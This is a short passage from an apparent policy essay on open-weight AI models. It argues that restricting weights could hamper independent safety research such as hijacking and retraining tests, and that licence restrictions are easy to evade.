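Restrictions could also weaken safety research. O'Brien and colleagues needed the weights to test whether their filtered models would withstand retraining, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to measure how easily outsiders could hijack it. Toh and Jain accept that open weights allow independent audits and reproducible research, and they would give auditors special access to restricted models. Established institutes could probably get this access, but students and unknown programmers, who also find flaws, might not.

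If only the EU imposed strict conditions, a foreign developer could respond by excluding Europe in its licence. A European firm would then have to find another model or take on the developer's duties. A home user willing to break the licence could still download the weights. Özcan and colleagues note reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited military use.
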